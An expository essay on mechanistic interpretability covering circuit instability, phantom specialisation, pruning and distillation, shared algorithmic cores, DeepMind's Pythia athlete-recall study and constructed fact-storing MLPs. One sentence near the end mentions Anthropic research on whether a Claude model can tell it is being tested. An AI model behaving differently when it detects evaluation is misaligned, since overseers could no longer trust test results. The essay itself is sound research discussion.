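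In language models nobody can check every circuit, but one can see how much the answer moves when the method changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They mostly used fast gradient-based searches, on three tasks: indirect objects, later years, and making a verb agree with its subject. They measured the overlap of two circuits with edge sets E₁ and E₂ by the Jaccard index:

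J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common.

First they drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, with replacement, and ran the search on each. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The average was 0.79 with freshly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones.

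The instability starts before any search, in the measured effects of individual connections. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection on indirect-object prompts typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. Gradient estimates of these effects varied more, often by more than their average. A search that keeps every connection scoring above a cut-off therefore produces different circuits when these averages shift slightly.

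Choices of method mattered even more. On the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one combination of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave a circuit with 10. The two circuits shared three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), but they matched the full model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19% and 20% of prompts.

That pair is decent evidence that different circuits can fit equally well, but most of the other Llama results aren't. The circuits for indirect objects had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts, and those for subject–verb agreement disagreed on 73% to 76%. When circuits fit this badly, their differences show that the search failed, not that the model has many valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues treat both cases as instability, but a better search could help only with the bad fits,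 because it can't choose between two circuits that fit equally well.

One recommendation is to rerun the circuit search on resampled prompts and report how much the circuits vary. Another is to replace the single circuit with a probability distribution over circuits. The equivalent for an effective model would be to build it several times from different prompts and see which parts appear every time.

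### Different circuits with the same function

In the study of 75 Pythia circuits mentioned earlier, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such structural differences are meaningful. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten distractor words, and then the first five again. The model has to supply the sixth word. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a control mixture. The team ran the circuit search three times for each of the five conditions in each model.

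The circuits for rare and common words looked specialised, because they contained different connections and the circuits for rarer words were consistently larger. This would suggest that Pythia copies rare words differently from common ones.

The circuits' apparent specialisation by band didn't hold up. Connections found only in one band's circuits also helped with the other bands. In the four larger models, the core of connections shared by most bands was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions, which swap activations from a run on one input into a run on another, showed that activations from one band could replace those from another. Repeated searches within a single band also gave different circuits that worked equally well. The team calls this pattern phantom specialisation.

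A null result like this could mean that the tests are weak, so the team tried their method where there was a real difference to find. They trained small transformers on a task with two cues. After one cue the model had to copy from the prompt, and after the other it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different components for the two rules, and the method found differences in both structure and function in those models. The method also has reasonable statistical power, with an 80% chance of detecting that circuits did better on their own band by 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. It can't rule out specialisation in smaller units, such as features inside one component.

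The scoring method affected the conclusion. Keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, a common practice, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. With the extra connections included, all the circuits look good, so comparing them is useless.

The many circuits in this case seem to share one mechanism and differ only in dispensable connections. Small differences in the prompts decide which of those connections the search keeps. This is less troubling than the Boolean networks, whose competing explanations involved different algorithms. But it doesn't mean that structural differences are always noise, since Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work in which models repeated text through qualitatively different internal computations.

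### Same outputs, different response

A fitted function that replaces a layer may also produce the same outputs by a different mechanism, because its weights don't come from the original. Chris Olah of Anthropic calls this problem mechanistic unfaithfulness and explored it with a toy model in 2025. The two small networks at the start of this section show how it can arise.

Suppose the difference network is the original layer, and we fit a replacement to its outputs on the four possible inputs. The sum network would fit them perfectly. But if we start from the input (1, 0) and raise x to 1.1, the original's output rises from 1 to 1.1. In the sum network, u becomes 1.1 and v becomes 0.1, so the output falls from 1 to 0.9. Someone who used the replacement to predict the effect of this small intervention would get the direction wrong.

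The remedy is to fit the replacement to more varied inputs. At (0.5, 0.5) the original gives 0 and the sum network gives 1, so a single extra example would expose the difference. One can also train or test the replacement on both its output and how that output responds to small changes in the input. Testing these responses is especially useful for Anthropic's local replacement models, which match the original on their own prompt by construction, so only an intervention can reveal a mismatch there.

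### Pruned and distilled networks

The opposite mistake is to assume that a mechanism still works because its parts remain. In the pruning study, Faumi and Sumanathilaka deleted attention heads or MLP neurons from GPT-2 without retraining and examined the circuit that identifies indirect objects. Deleting 30% of the neurons, chosen by the size of their weights as is common, left all 26 of the circuit's heads in place. But the name-copying heads then pushed the model towards the wrong name. Their contribution to the logit difference fell from +3.58 to −1.10, and the model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%.

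One of the main heads gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the name it should have copied. It still copied whatever it attended to, but the damaged residual stream made it attend to the wrong name. Deleting half of the attention heads by a similar rule removed the circuit's output heads entirely, and accuracy was 46%, close to guessing.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka present the reversal as damage that standard measures miss. This is true of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts general text (lower is better). The reversed model scored 74.6, better than the 140.1 of a model with 30% of its heads deleted at random. But the problem is obvious from the reversed model's accuracy on the task itself, which was 17.7%, far below chance. None of the 12 pruned models kept the original's performance on this task, so the study has no example of a changed mechanism producing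 right answers. It does show that a head with unchanged weights can do the opposite of what it usually does when its input changes. Part of the cause may be that deleting a neuron amounts to zero ablation, so an effective model that stores averages should suffer less.

Comparing a distilled model with its teacher tests whether the student also acquired the teacher's mechanisms. DistilGPT-2 has six layers to GPT-2's twelve. Its makers initialized it with copies of every other layer of GPT-2 and trained it partly to match GPT-2's predictions. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared the two models on two tasks.

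| | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object: accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Indirect object: average logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Later year: accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Later year: probability on valid years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

On indirect-object prompts, the student prefers the wrong name, possibly because that name appears twice in the prompt and the right one only once. The researchers found no student head that does the job of GPT-2's name-copying heads. Some had similar attention patterns, with correlations up to 0.78, but none preferred the right name to the repeated one, so similar attention is evidently not enough to establish that two heads have the same function.

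The later-year task went better. GPT-2 uses a head in layer 9, L9H1, to attend to the year it has to exceed. In DistilGPT-2, L4H1 has almost the same attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student actively remapping the mechanism to an earlier layer. But the student may have simply inherited L9H1 as L4H1 and kept it through training. It began with copies of GPT-2's layers, its fifth layer out of six corresponds in depth to GPT-2's layer 9, and both heads are number 1 in their layers. Comparing the student with its starting weights would show whether it inherited the head.

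The comparison also covers only this head's attention pattern. The researchers say a complete case would trace the whole causal chain, from reading the year to producing a later one. Until someone does that, the later-year result suggests that the extracted model kept one important part of the original mechanism, and perhaps the rest.

### What different models have in common

One reply to non-uniqueness is that several descriptions can be true together. If GPT-2 has main heads and backups, then it contains both a circuit with the main heads and a circuit with the backups. A description in terms of heads can also be true alongside one in terms of individual weights. But "it counts the ones" and "it has a neuron for each bit" predict different results when someone swaps u, so they can't both be true of the same two neurons.

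Schiffman offers another reply in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (2026). If training determines what a network does but not how it does it, many details of any one network are accidental, so researchers should look for what separately trained networks have in common.

Schiffman's method looks for a few directions in a layer's activations that matter for a task. Let each row of H be the activation on one prompt, with the average subtracted, and let J contain the gradients of the task's outputs with respect to those activations. The method decomposes their product:

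H Jᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ

A direction scores highly if the activations vary along it and the outputs are sensitive to it. A direction that lacks either property contributes nothing. The r highest-scoring directions form the core, and P is the projection onto them. The core is sufficient if the model still does the task when Ph replaces the activation h. It is necessary if performance drops to near chance when h − Ph replaces h.

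In the first experiment, three one-layer transformers learned to predict a sequence of four symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Their weights were almost unrelated. In each transformer, a core of three dimensions out of 64 was both necessary and sufficient for the task. The cores were nearly perpendicular to one another, but a linear change of coordinates matched them with an average correlation of about 0.99.

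Schiffman then fitted a matrix A that predicts the next position's core activation from the current one. Changing coordinates by an invertible matrix T turns A into T A T⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues, so eigenvalues can be compared across networks that use different coordinates. In all three networks, the eigenvalues matched those of the process that generated the symbols.

This match may be close to automatic, which would make it weak evidence that the networks had learned the process. If the core activation depends only on the current symbol, there are four possible activations, and four points in general position always span three dimensions. The best prediction of the next activation is an average of those points weighted by the true transition probabilities, so the fitted matrix has the true eigenvalues wherever the points are. A network that only kept the symbols apart would give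 the same result, so the ablations are better evidence.

A second experiment, on addition modulo 53, is more informative because the result changes during training. The networks first memorised their training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. Schiffman fitted a matrix for the step "add 1". Its eigenvalues were scattered until the networks began to generalise, and then moved onto the unit circle, so the matrix acted as a set of rotations. Separately trained networks all used rotations, but not the same ones.

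The method also found common structure in six pretrained models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In each model, the core for subject–verb agreement was a single direction. The score is the probability that a model leans more towards a plural verb on a plural prompt than on a singular one, so 0.5 is chance. Keeping only the core direction gave scores of 0.91 or higher, and reflecting activations along it gave scores of 0.10 or lower. Positions along the direction correlated between model families, with coefficients from 0.62 to 0.94.

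Removing the direction gave scores of 0.25 or lower, well below chance, so what remains still distinguishes singular from plural but tends to pick the wrong one. It may be following a nearer noun, such as "cabinets" in "The key next to the cabinets". Either way, the single direction doesn't contain all of these models' information about number.

For indirect objects, a core at the last token of the prompt was sufficient in all six models, but removing it did little harm, so Schiffman took cores at both the repeated name and the last token. A linear map from the first core to the second, fitted without any interventions, predicted 61% to 87% of the change at the last token when Schiffman swapped the first core's activation. A map taken from another model, once Schiffman had aligned the two models' activations, predicted 60% on average, compared with 77% for the model's own map.

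These shared cores show what models tend to have in common when they do a task, whereas an effective model is supposed to show how one particular model does it. If Pythia recalls athletes' sports through a mechanism that is an accident of its training, an effective model of Pythia should include that mechanism.

A core can be enough to do a task and still leave out dimensions that the original model uses for it. For indirect objects, 6 to 51 dimensions across the two places were enough to do the task, but disabling it required removing 16 to 143. In the addition networks, this gap widened with further training under weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions needed to do the task stayed about the same, but more and more had to be removed before performance fell to chance, because the networks spread the same computation over more rotations. A search for the smallest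 part that still gives the right answers would find one or a few of the rotations the network uses and discard the rest.

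## What studying an extracted model has taught

Extracting the athlete model gave Google DeepMind the well-defined problem of explaining how five MLP layers turn the sum of two name vectors into a sport. The team tested two hypotheses and found both false as stated, though the second may be partly right. The team wrote that it had mostly failed at the ambitious version of its goal. The tests still rule out some simple accounts of how the layers work, and the failure led the team to make an argument about which computations anyone can expect to explain.

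### Two hypotheses

Recalling Michael Jordan's sport requires a logical AND, because the answer depends on both names together. One neuron can compute it. Let m be 1 if the first name is Michael and j be 1 if the surname is Jordan, with each 0 otherwise. Then ReLU(m + j − 1) is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else. Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smoother function that can do nearly the same.

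The team's simplest hypothesis, single-step detokenization, was that many neurons in MLPs 2 to 6 each compute ANDs directly from an athlete's first and last names. A neuron that detects Michael Jordan would add all the facts Pythia has stored about him to the residual stream at once. The neurons would work in parallel, without using one another's outputs. Because a separate neuron for every athlete would be wasteful, each neuron would handle several athletes, and each athlete would be handled by several neurons.

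In the alternative, hash and lookup, the early layers scramble each name into a vector nearly perpendicular to every other name's vector, even when the names share a token. Later layers then map these vectors to sports. Scrambling removes the problem with swapped names, so a single neuron can respond to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan but not to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. In the strict version, the early layers contain no facts and treat famous and unknown names alike.

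### Evidence against a single step

If the neurons work in parallel, cutting the connections between the MLP layers should barely affect performance. The team mean-ablated the path from each MLP layer to each later one, but left the layers' outputs to the attention heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially for paths starting at MLP 2. This is only weak evidence against single-step detokenization, because MLP 2 might do something trivial that later layers depend on, such as doubling the surname's vector. Cutting the path would then reduce performance even though MLP 2 had computed nothing of interest.

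A second test used nine facts Pythia has learned about Michael Jordan, including his sport, his league, his shirt number and the film he starred in. The test ran in Pythia itself because the effective model can only output a sport. The team mean-ablated each neuron in MLPs 2 to 6 at the token "Jordan" and recorded how much the log probability of each correct answer changed. If the same neurons supply every fact about him, the neurons that matter for one fact should matter for the others.

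The correlations were very low for every pair of facts except the year the NBA drafted the athlete and the year he played at the Olympics. That pair had a moderate correlation, perhaps because both answers are years. Even "basketball" and "NBA" seem to depend on largely different neurons. This falsifies the claim that a neuron supplies all the facts at once, at least for this athlete, but each neuron could still supply a few of them. Ablating neurons one at a time can also mislead if other neurons compensate.

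The most direct test asked whether the neurons compute the ANDs themselves. For a first name A and a surname B, the team defined the non-linear excess of a quantity as

excess = E(A and B) − E(B without A) − E(A without B) + E(neither)

where E is the average over names of the stated kind. The table shows it for three simple functions.

| Function | Michael Jordan | Other Jordans | Other Michaels | Neither | Excess |
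|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing a neuron's excess before and after its non-linear function shows how much of the AND the neuron computes. If the inputs for the four groups are 1, 0, 0 and −1, their excess is 0, so the names have only been added up. A ReLU changes the −1 to 0, which raises the excess to 1, so this neuron computes the entire AND. If the input for Michael Jordan is 4 instead of 1, the excess is 3 before the ReLU and 4 after it, so the neuron contributes only a quarter of the AND and earlier layers have computed the rest.

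Single-step detokenization requires a score close to 100%, but the median was about 23% among neurons with a significant direct effect on L16H20, the head that reads the sport. The team considers this strong evidence against the hypothesis, because it means that earlier layers have already combined the names. But some of these neurons only amplify a sport that is already present, so they should score low regardless of what the other neurons do. The team also made many subjective choices in designing the test and doesn't want to rely on it too heavily, although the result seemed to hold under different choices.

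### A neuron for baseball

The computation is spread over many neurons, but a few are meaningful by themselves. The clearest is L5N6045, neuron 6045 in layer 5, which responds to baseball players. It activates more strongly on a random baseball player than on a random other athlete 89.3% of the time (its ROC AUC). Through attention head L16H20, it raises the baseball logit and lowers the football logit.

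Pythia uses this neuron. Mean-ablating it raises the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which corresponds to a drop in the typical probability of the right answer from about 85% to about 75%. Zero-ablating it raises the loss to 0.559, which corresponds to a probability of about 57%.

The neuron acts partly as an amplifier. Its input and output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456, so it responds to roughly the signal it produces. But removing the neuron's output direction and two others that promote baseball through L16H20 lowered the AUC only from 88.7% to 83%, so the neuron must also respond to something other than an existing baseball signal of that kind.

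This looks more like lookup than single-step detokenization, because the neuron supplies one attribute for many people. The neuron isn't specific to baseball. In news articles it responded to baseball and sometimes to cricket, and on Wikipedia it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in a passage about football goalkeeping. One reader suggested that "goal" is evidence against American football, which the neuron also suppresses.

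### Evidence for and against hashing

Linear probes trained on the residual stream improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Under strict hashing, they should have done no better than chance until the lookup began, and then improved sharply. The early layers clearly contain information about the sport, so the strict hypothesis is false. However, accuracy jumped noticeably between layers 4 and 5, which the baseball neuron only partly explains, so the later layers may specialise somewhat in lookup.

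Another result is evidence against the idea that the MLP layers only scramble names. The team combined the athletes' first names and surnames in every possible way and compared the names of known people with the rest. The layers' outputs were larger for known names, even in MLP 1. Layers that only scrambled would treat both groups alike.

The best evidence for hashing comes from swapping names. The vectors that enter MLP 2 for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan add up to the same total as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, and the team measured how far later vectors departed from this equality. Most MLP outputs were 60% to 70% of the way to having no such linear structure. The residual stream, which still carries the original sum, went from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6. The layers therefore do break up the sum, but any mechanism that gets the sports right must do this to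 some extent, including single-step detokenization. Google DeepMind expects that an MLP with random weights would be decent at hashing, so a comparison with one would help to show whether Pythia's layers do anything special.

One further experiment seemed to show that the layers do look up individual athletes. If they do, each athlete's vector should contain something specific to that person that the baseball neuron uses. For each athlete, the team removed everything in the residual stream that lay in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors, which took up about 60% of the stream's dimensions. The baseball neuron still had an AUC of about 60% on what remained, compared with 50% for chance.

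The team later decided that this result could be illusory, because the procedure doesn't remove everything the athletes share. Suppose the baseball direction is (1, 0), one player's vector is exactly (1, 0), and the only other player's vector is (1, 1), which is the baseball direction plus noise. Removing the first player's component along (1, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which still contains half of the shared baseball signal. The same can happen with 1,500 noisy vectors, so the neuron may have been responding to a signal common to all baseball players.

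This leaves a partial version of hash and lookup, in which early layers mostly scramble names but also store some facts, and later layers reinforce those facts. The evidence broadly supports this version, but the team found it extremely hard to falsify because nearly any smooth improvement across the layers would fit it.

### Why there may be nothing to find

Google DeepMind then asked whether the task itself prevented an explanation. It distinguished features specific to one input, such as "is Michael Jordan", from features shared by many, such as "is called George". The argument goes like this:

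1. In a pure memorisation task, known examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is.
2. So no shared feature of the inputs helps to determine the answer. If one did, a model could use it to make better guesses about new examples.
3. The steps inside a network that does the task can therefore represent only irrelevant shared features or combinations of features specific to single inputs.
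4. Those combinations have no simpler meaning, since no relevant shared feature exists and the network has no need to compute irrelevant ones.
5. So nobody can break the computation into meaningful steps, and the only complete account is a list of inputs and answers.

("Plays basketball" is a shared feature, but it doesn't count here because it is the answer the network has to find.)

The third step describes each neuron by its output for each name on the list. If a neuron outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, we can write it as "3 × is LeBron James + 1 × is Aaron Judge" and so on. Every neuron is then a lookup table, and the network adds up the tables. This description is exact however the network works, because it only lists the neuron's outputs. For images, there may be a better description, such as "responds to a vertical edge on the left", but for memorised facts there may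 be none.

The fourth step of the argument is the weakest, because a network with one neuron per athlete would memorise the facts and still be easy to understand, though it would waste neurons. So the argument gives a good reason why training needn't produce a network with meaningful steps, but it doesn't prove that no such network can exist.

It also doesn't rule out structure in how the network combines individually meaningless steps. Google DeepMind mentions bagging, in which many weak, independent classifiers vote. If 101 independent neurons are each right about a yes-or-no fact 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. But whenever a hypothesis like this fails, there are several similar ones to try next, and they are often harder to test.

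A model can sometimes guess an athlete's sport without memorising it, since some surnames indicate the sport and a name's cultural origin may be a clue. The team compares this to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but speakers still have to memorise exceptions such as "children". A network could have meaningful steps for the rule and none for the exceptions. Facts can also help predict each other, as a person's sport and league do. But rules of thumb alone would leave Pythia well short of its actual accuracy on athletes, so most of the task should still be memorisation.

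### Objections to the explanation

The team also trained networks of one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to random labels. These networks were no easier to interpret than the five layers, even though the team knew all the data and could generate as much as it liked. This is some evidence against the objection that the five layers were hard to explain only because 1,500 answers give so little information about 50,000 neurons that also do other things, although the team didn't publish the experiments in detail because the results were uniformly negative.

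A better objection is that the team deliberately picked facts with little structure, so its failure is weak evidence about more structured tasks. Results from weight-sparse models with readable circuits and from decompiled programs both suggest that algorithmic tasks are more promising. We should expect this difference if the memorisation argument is right.

The team also did not try some methods, including sparse autoencoders. They guessed that these would find features such as "first name is Michael" and perhaps "is Michael Jordan", but wouldn't show how the weights turn the first into the second. They gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work by one person, but acknowledged that they were nowhere near ruling out an explanation.

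The team advised treating the early MLP layers as a black box that supplies a "multi-token embedding", one vector for a name spread over several tokens. Researchers can then study what the vector contains and how later layers use it. However, without understanding the early layers, it may be hard to check that we have found every fact they add. As a partial check, the team suggests measuring how much of the model's performance the known facts account for.

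One author later reviewed the project and still thought it had been worth trying, but called the results fairly negative. They considered it one of the more trustworthy studies of factual recall, but had seen little work build on it and had come to favour other approaches, such as transcoders.

A reader proposed instead changing one athlete's sport in the list of facts and retraining MLPs 2 to 6 on the list, starting from their original weights and penalizing large changes to them. The weights that change might show where Pythia stores that fact. Repeating the process for the same athlete, other athletes and facts besides the sport would show how widely each fact is spread and whether different facts about one person share neurons. However, retraining may leave the old fact in place and add a stronger one that overrides it. The changed weights would then show where a fact can be stored, which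 may not be where Pythia stored the original.

### How an MLP can store facts

Later research has made more progress by constructing MLPs that store facts than by analyzing trained ones. Storing F facts, each with V possible answers, takes at least about F log V bits. Earlier experiments had found that trained language models store facts using a number of parameters within a constant factor of the minimum, but no known method of constructing an MLP was as efficient.

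Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, came much closer. Their MLP maps each input to a compressed code for its answer, then expands the code with a linear layer. It needs 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the best earlier construction. They also found a measure of how easily the answers' vectors can be told apart that predicts how large an MLP must be, for both constructed and trained MLPs (R² above 97%). This suggests that some limits on fact storage don't depend on the mechanism.

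A simpler design followed in July 2026. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, start with two random matrices A and G. For an input x, they compute

φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx)

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. To store facts with inputs k_i and answers v_i, they use the output matrix B = (1/F) Σ_i v_i φ(k_i)ᵀ. No training is needed. Given a query q, the MLP returns

Bφ(q) = (1/F) Σ_i v_i K(k_i, q), with K(k, q) = φ(k) · φ(q)

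This is a sum of the stored answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. With enough neurons, K is close to a multiple of (k · q)², and the square solves the problem of swapped names. Suppose each name's vector is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, the memory contains two real basketball players and two invented baseball players, and the query is Michael Jordan.

| Stored name | Sport | k · q | (k · q)² |
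|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball | 2 | 4 |
| Tim Duncan | basketball | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Duncan | baseball | 1 | 1 |
| Tim Jordan | baseball | 1 | 1 |

Without the square, both sports score 2 and the memory can't decide. With it, basketball wins by 4 to 2.

This construction resembles strict hash and lookup, because the random matrices only scramble the name and B holds all the facts. It shows that such a scheme can work efficiently, even in a single layer. But Pythia does the task over several layers, and the probes found information about the sport in the early ones, so Pythia doesn't use this exact scheme.

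Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP can be rewritten as a similarity-weighted memory of this kind, after correcting for correlations between its neurons. Because the result holds whatever the MLP computes, it can't explain how a particular one, such as Pythia's, works. The correction also requires at least as many examples as neurons, and each of Pythia's MLP layers has far more neurons than there are athletes.

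A stored fact must also survive imperfect queries, because attention never delivers exactly the right input. Garcia and colleagues therefore study the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one. For evenly spread vectors with d dimensions and m neurons, the smallest margin is at least

1 − C √( F log F / (m d) )

for some constant C. The fraction measures interference from the other facts, so the number of parameters, which is proportional to m times d, has to grow in step with F log F. In small transformers, an MLP became useful only when its margin was well above zero. The researchers could then replace all of a transformer's stored facts by swapping in another MLP. This worked almost perfectly, while the best earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30% when changing a tenth of the facts.

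*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) gives an exact limit for the simplest memory, a single matrix that maps d numbers to d numbers. Such a matrix can store p associations up to the point where p log p = d²/2, which would be about 260,000 associations with Pythia's 2,560 dimensions. But the formula can't apply to plain sums of name vectors, because of the problem with swapped names.

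In a summary of their work, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) call their approach "constructive, rather than mechanistic" and list how pretrained models store facts as an open question. Their constructed MLPs need 6 to 10 times as many parameters as trained ones to store the same facts, so training must find a more efficient method.

It may be possible to separate memorised facts from other computation without explaining either. *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines how shifting a model's weights slightly in some direction affects its average loss. The loss rises noticeably if many examples depend on that direction, but barely changes if only a few memorised examples do. Goodfire uses this difference to suppress memorised content. The method fits the idea that memorised facts share little structure,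 but it doesn't show how the weights encode any one of them.

### Small models that nobody understands

*AlgZoo*, a collection of models that the Alignment Research Center released in 2026, is evidence that an extract much smaller than the athlete model could still be hard to explain. Its creators don't think the field is close to fully understanding these models, even though each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, at least 170,000 times fewer than the athlete model's five layers. The models learned algorithmic tasks, so memorisation doesn't explain the difficulty.

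Their standard for full understanding is demanding, and researchers have explained some other small networks well, including ones that add numbers or match brackets. Small size helps because it makes exhaustive tests and proofs feasible. But a few hundred numbers can interact in ways that have no short description, so extracting a smaller model doesn't guarantee that anyone can explain it.

### Whether to keep trying

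Its failure in 2023 made Google DeepMind less optimistic about fully reverse-engineering models, though not about interpretability in general. By late 2025 it had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, as it describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for real safety goals.

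In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports the change with an example from Anthropic. When researchers there studied whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested, adding a vector to its activations worked better than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

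*AlgZoo* argues that researchers have put too much work into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. It adds that models with a few hundred parameters should probably become easy to understand before anyone understands one with billions.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the new practice of judging interpretability methods by their performance on proxy tasks. These methods are resource-intensive, and on such tasks they compete with less demanding methods that ignore a model's internals. The work that scores well then survives, but it may not be the work that teaches us most about the model. This is a real risk, but studying models without such tests has risks too. The orthogonal-projection experiment looked like progress until someone noticed the flaw, and a practical task might have exposed it sooner.

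The disagreement partly depends on whether any important questions require a weight-level explanation. In 2023, Google DeepMind asked for concrete examples in which a practical goal required understanding a computation in superposition. Pythia's recall of athletes' sports isn't such an example if the goal is only to find out which sport it associates with a name, because a linear probe can do that.
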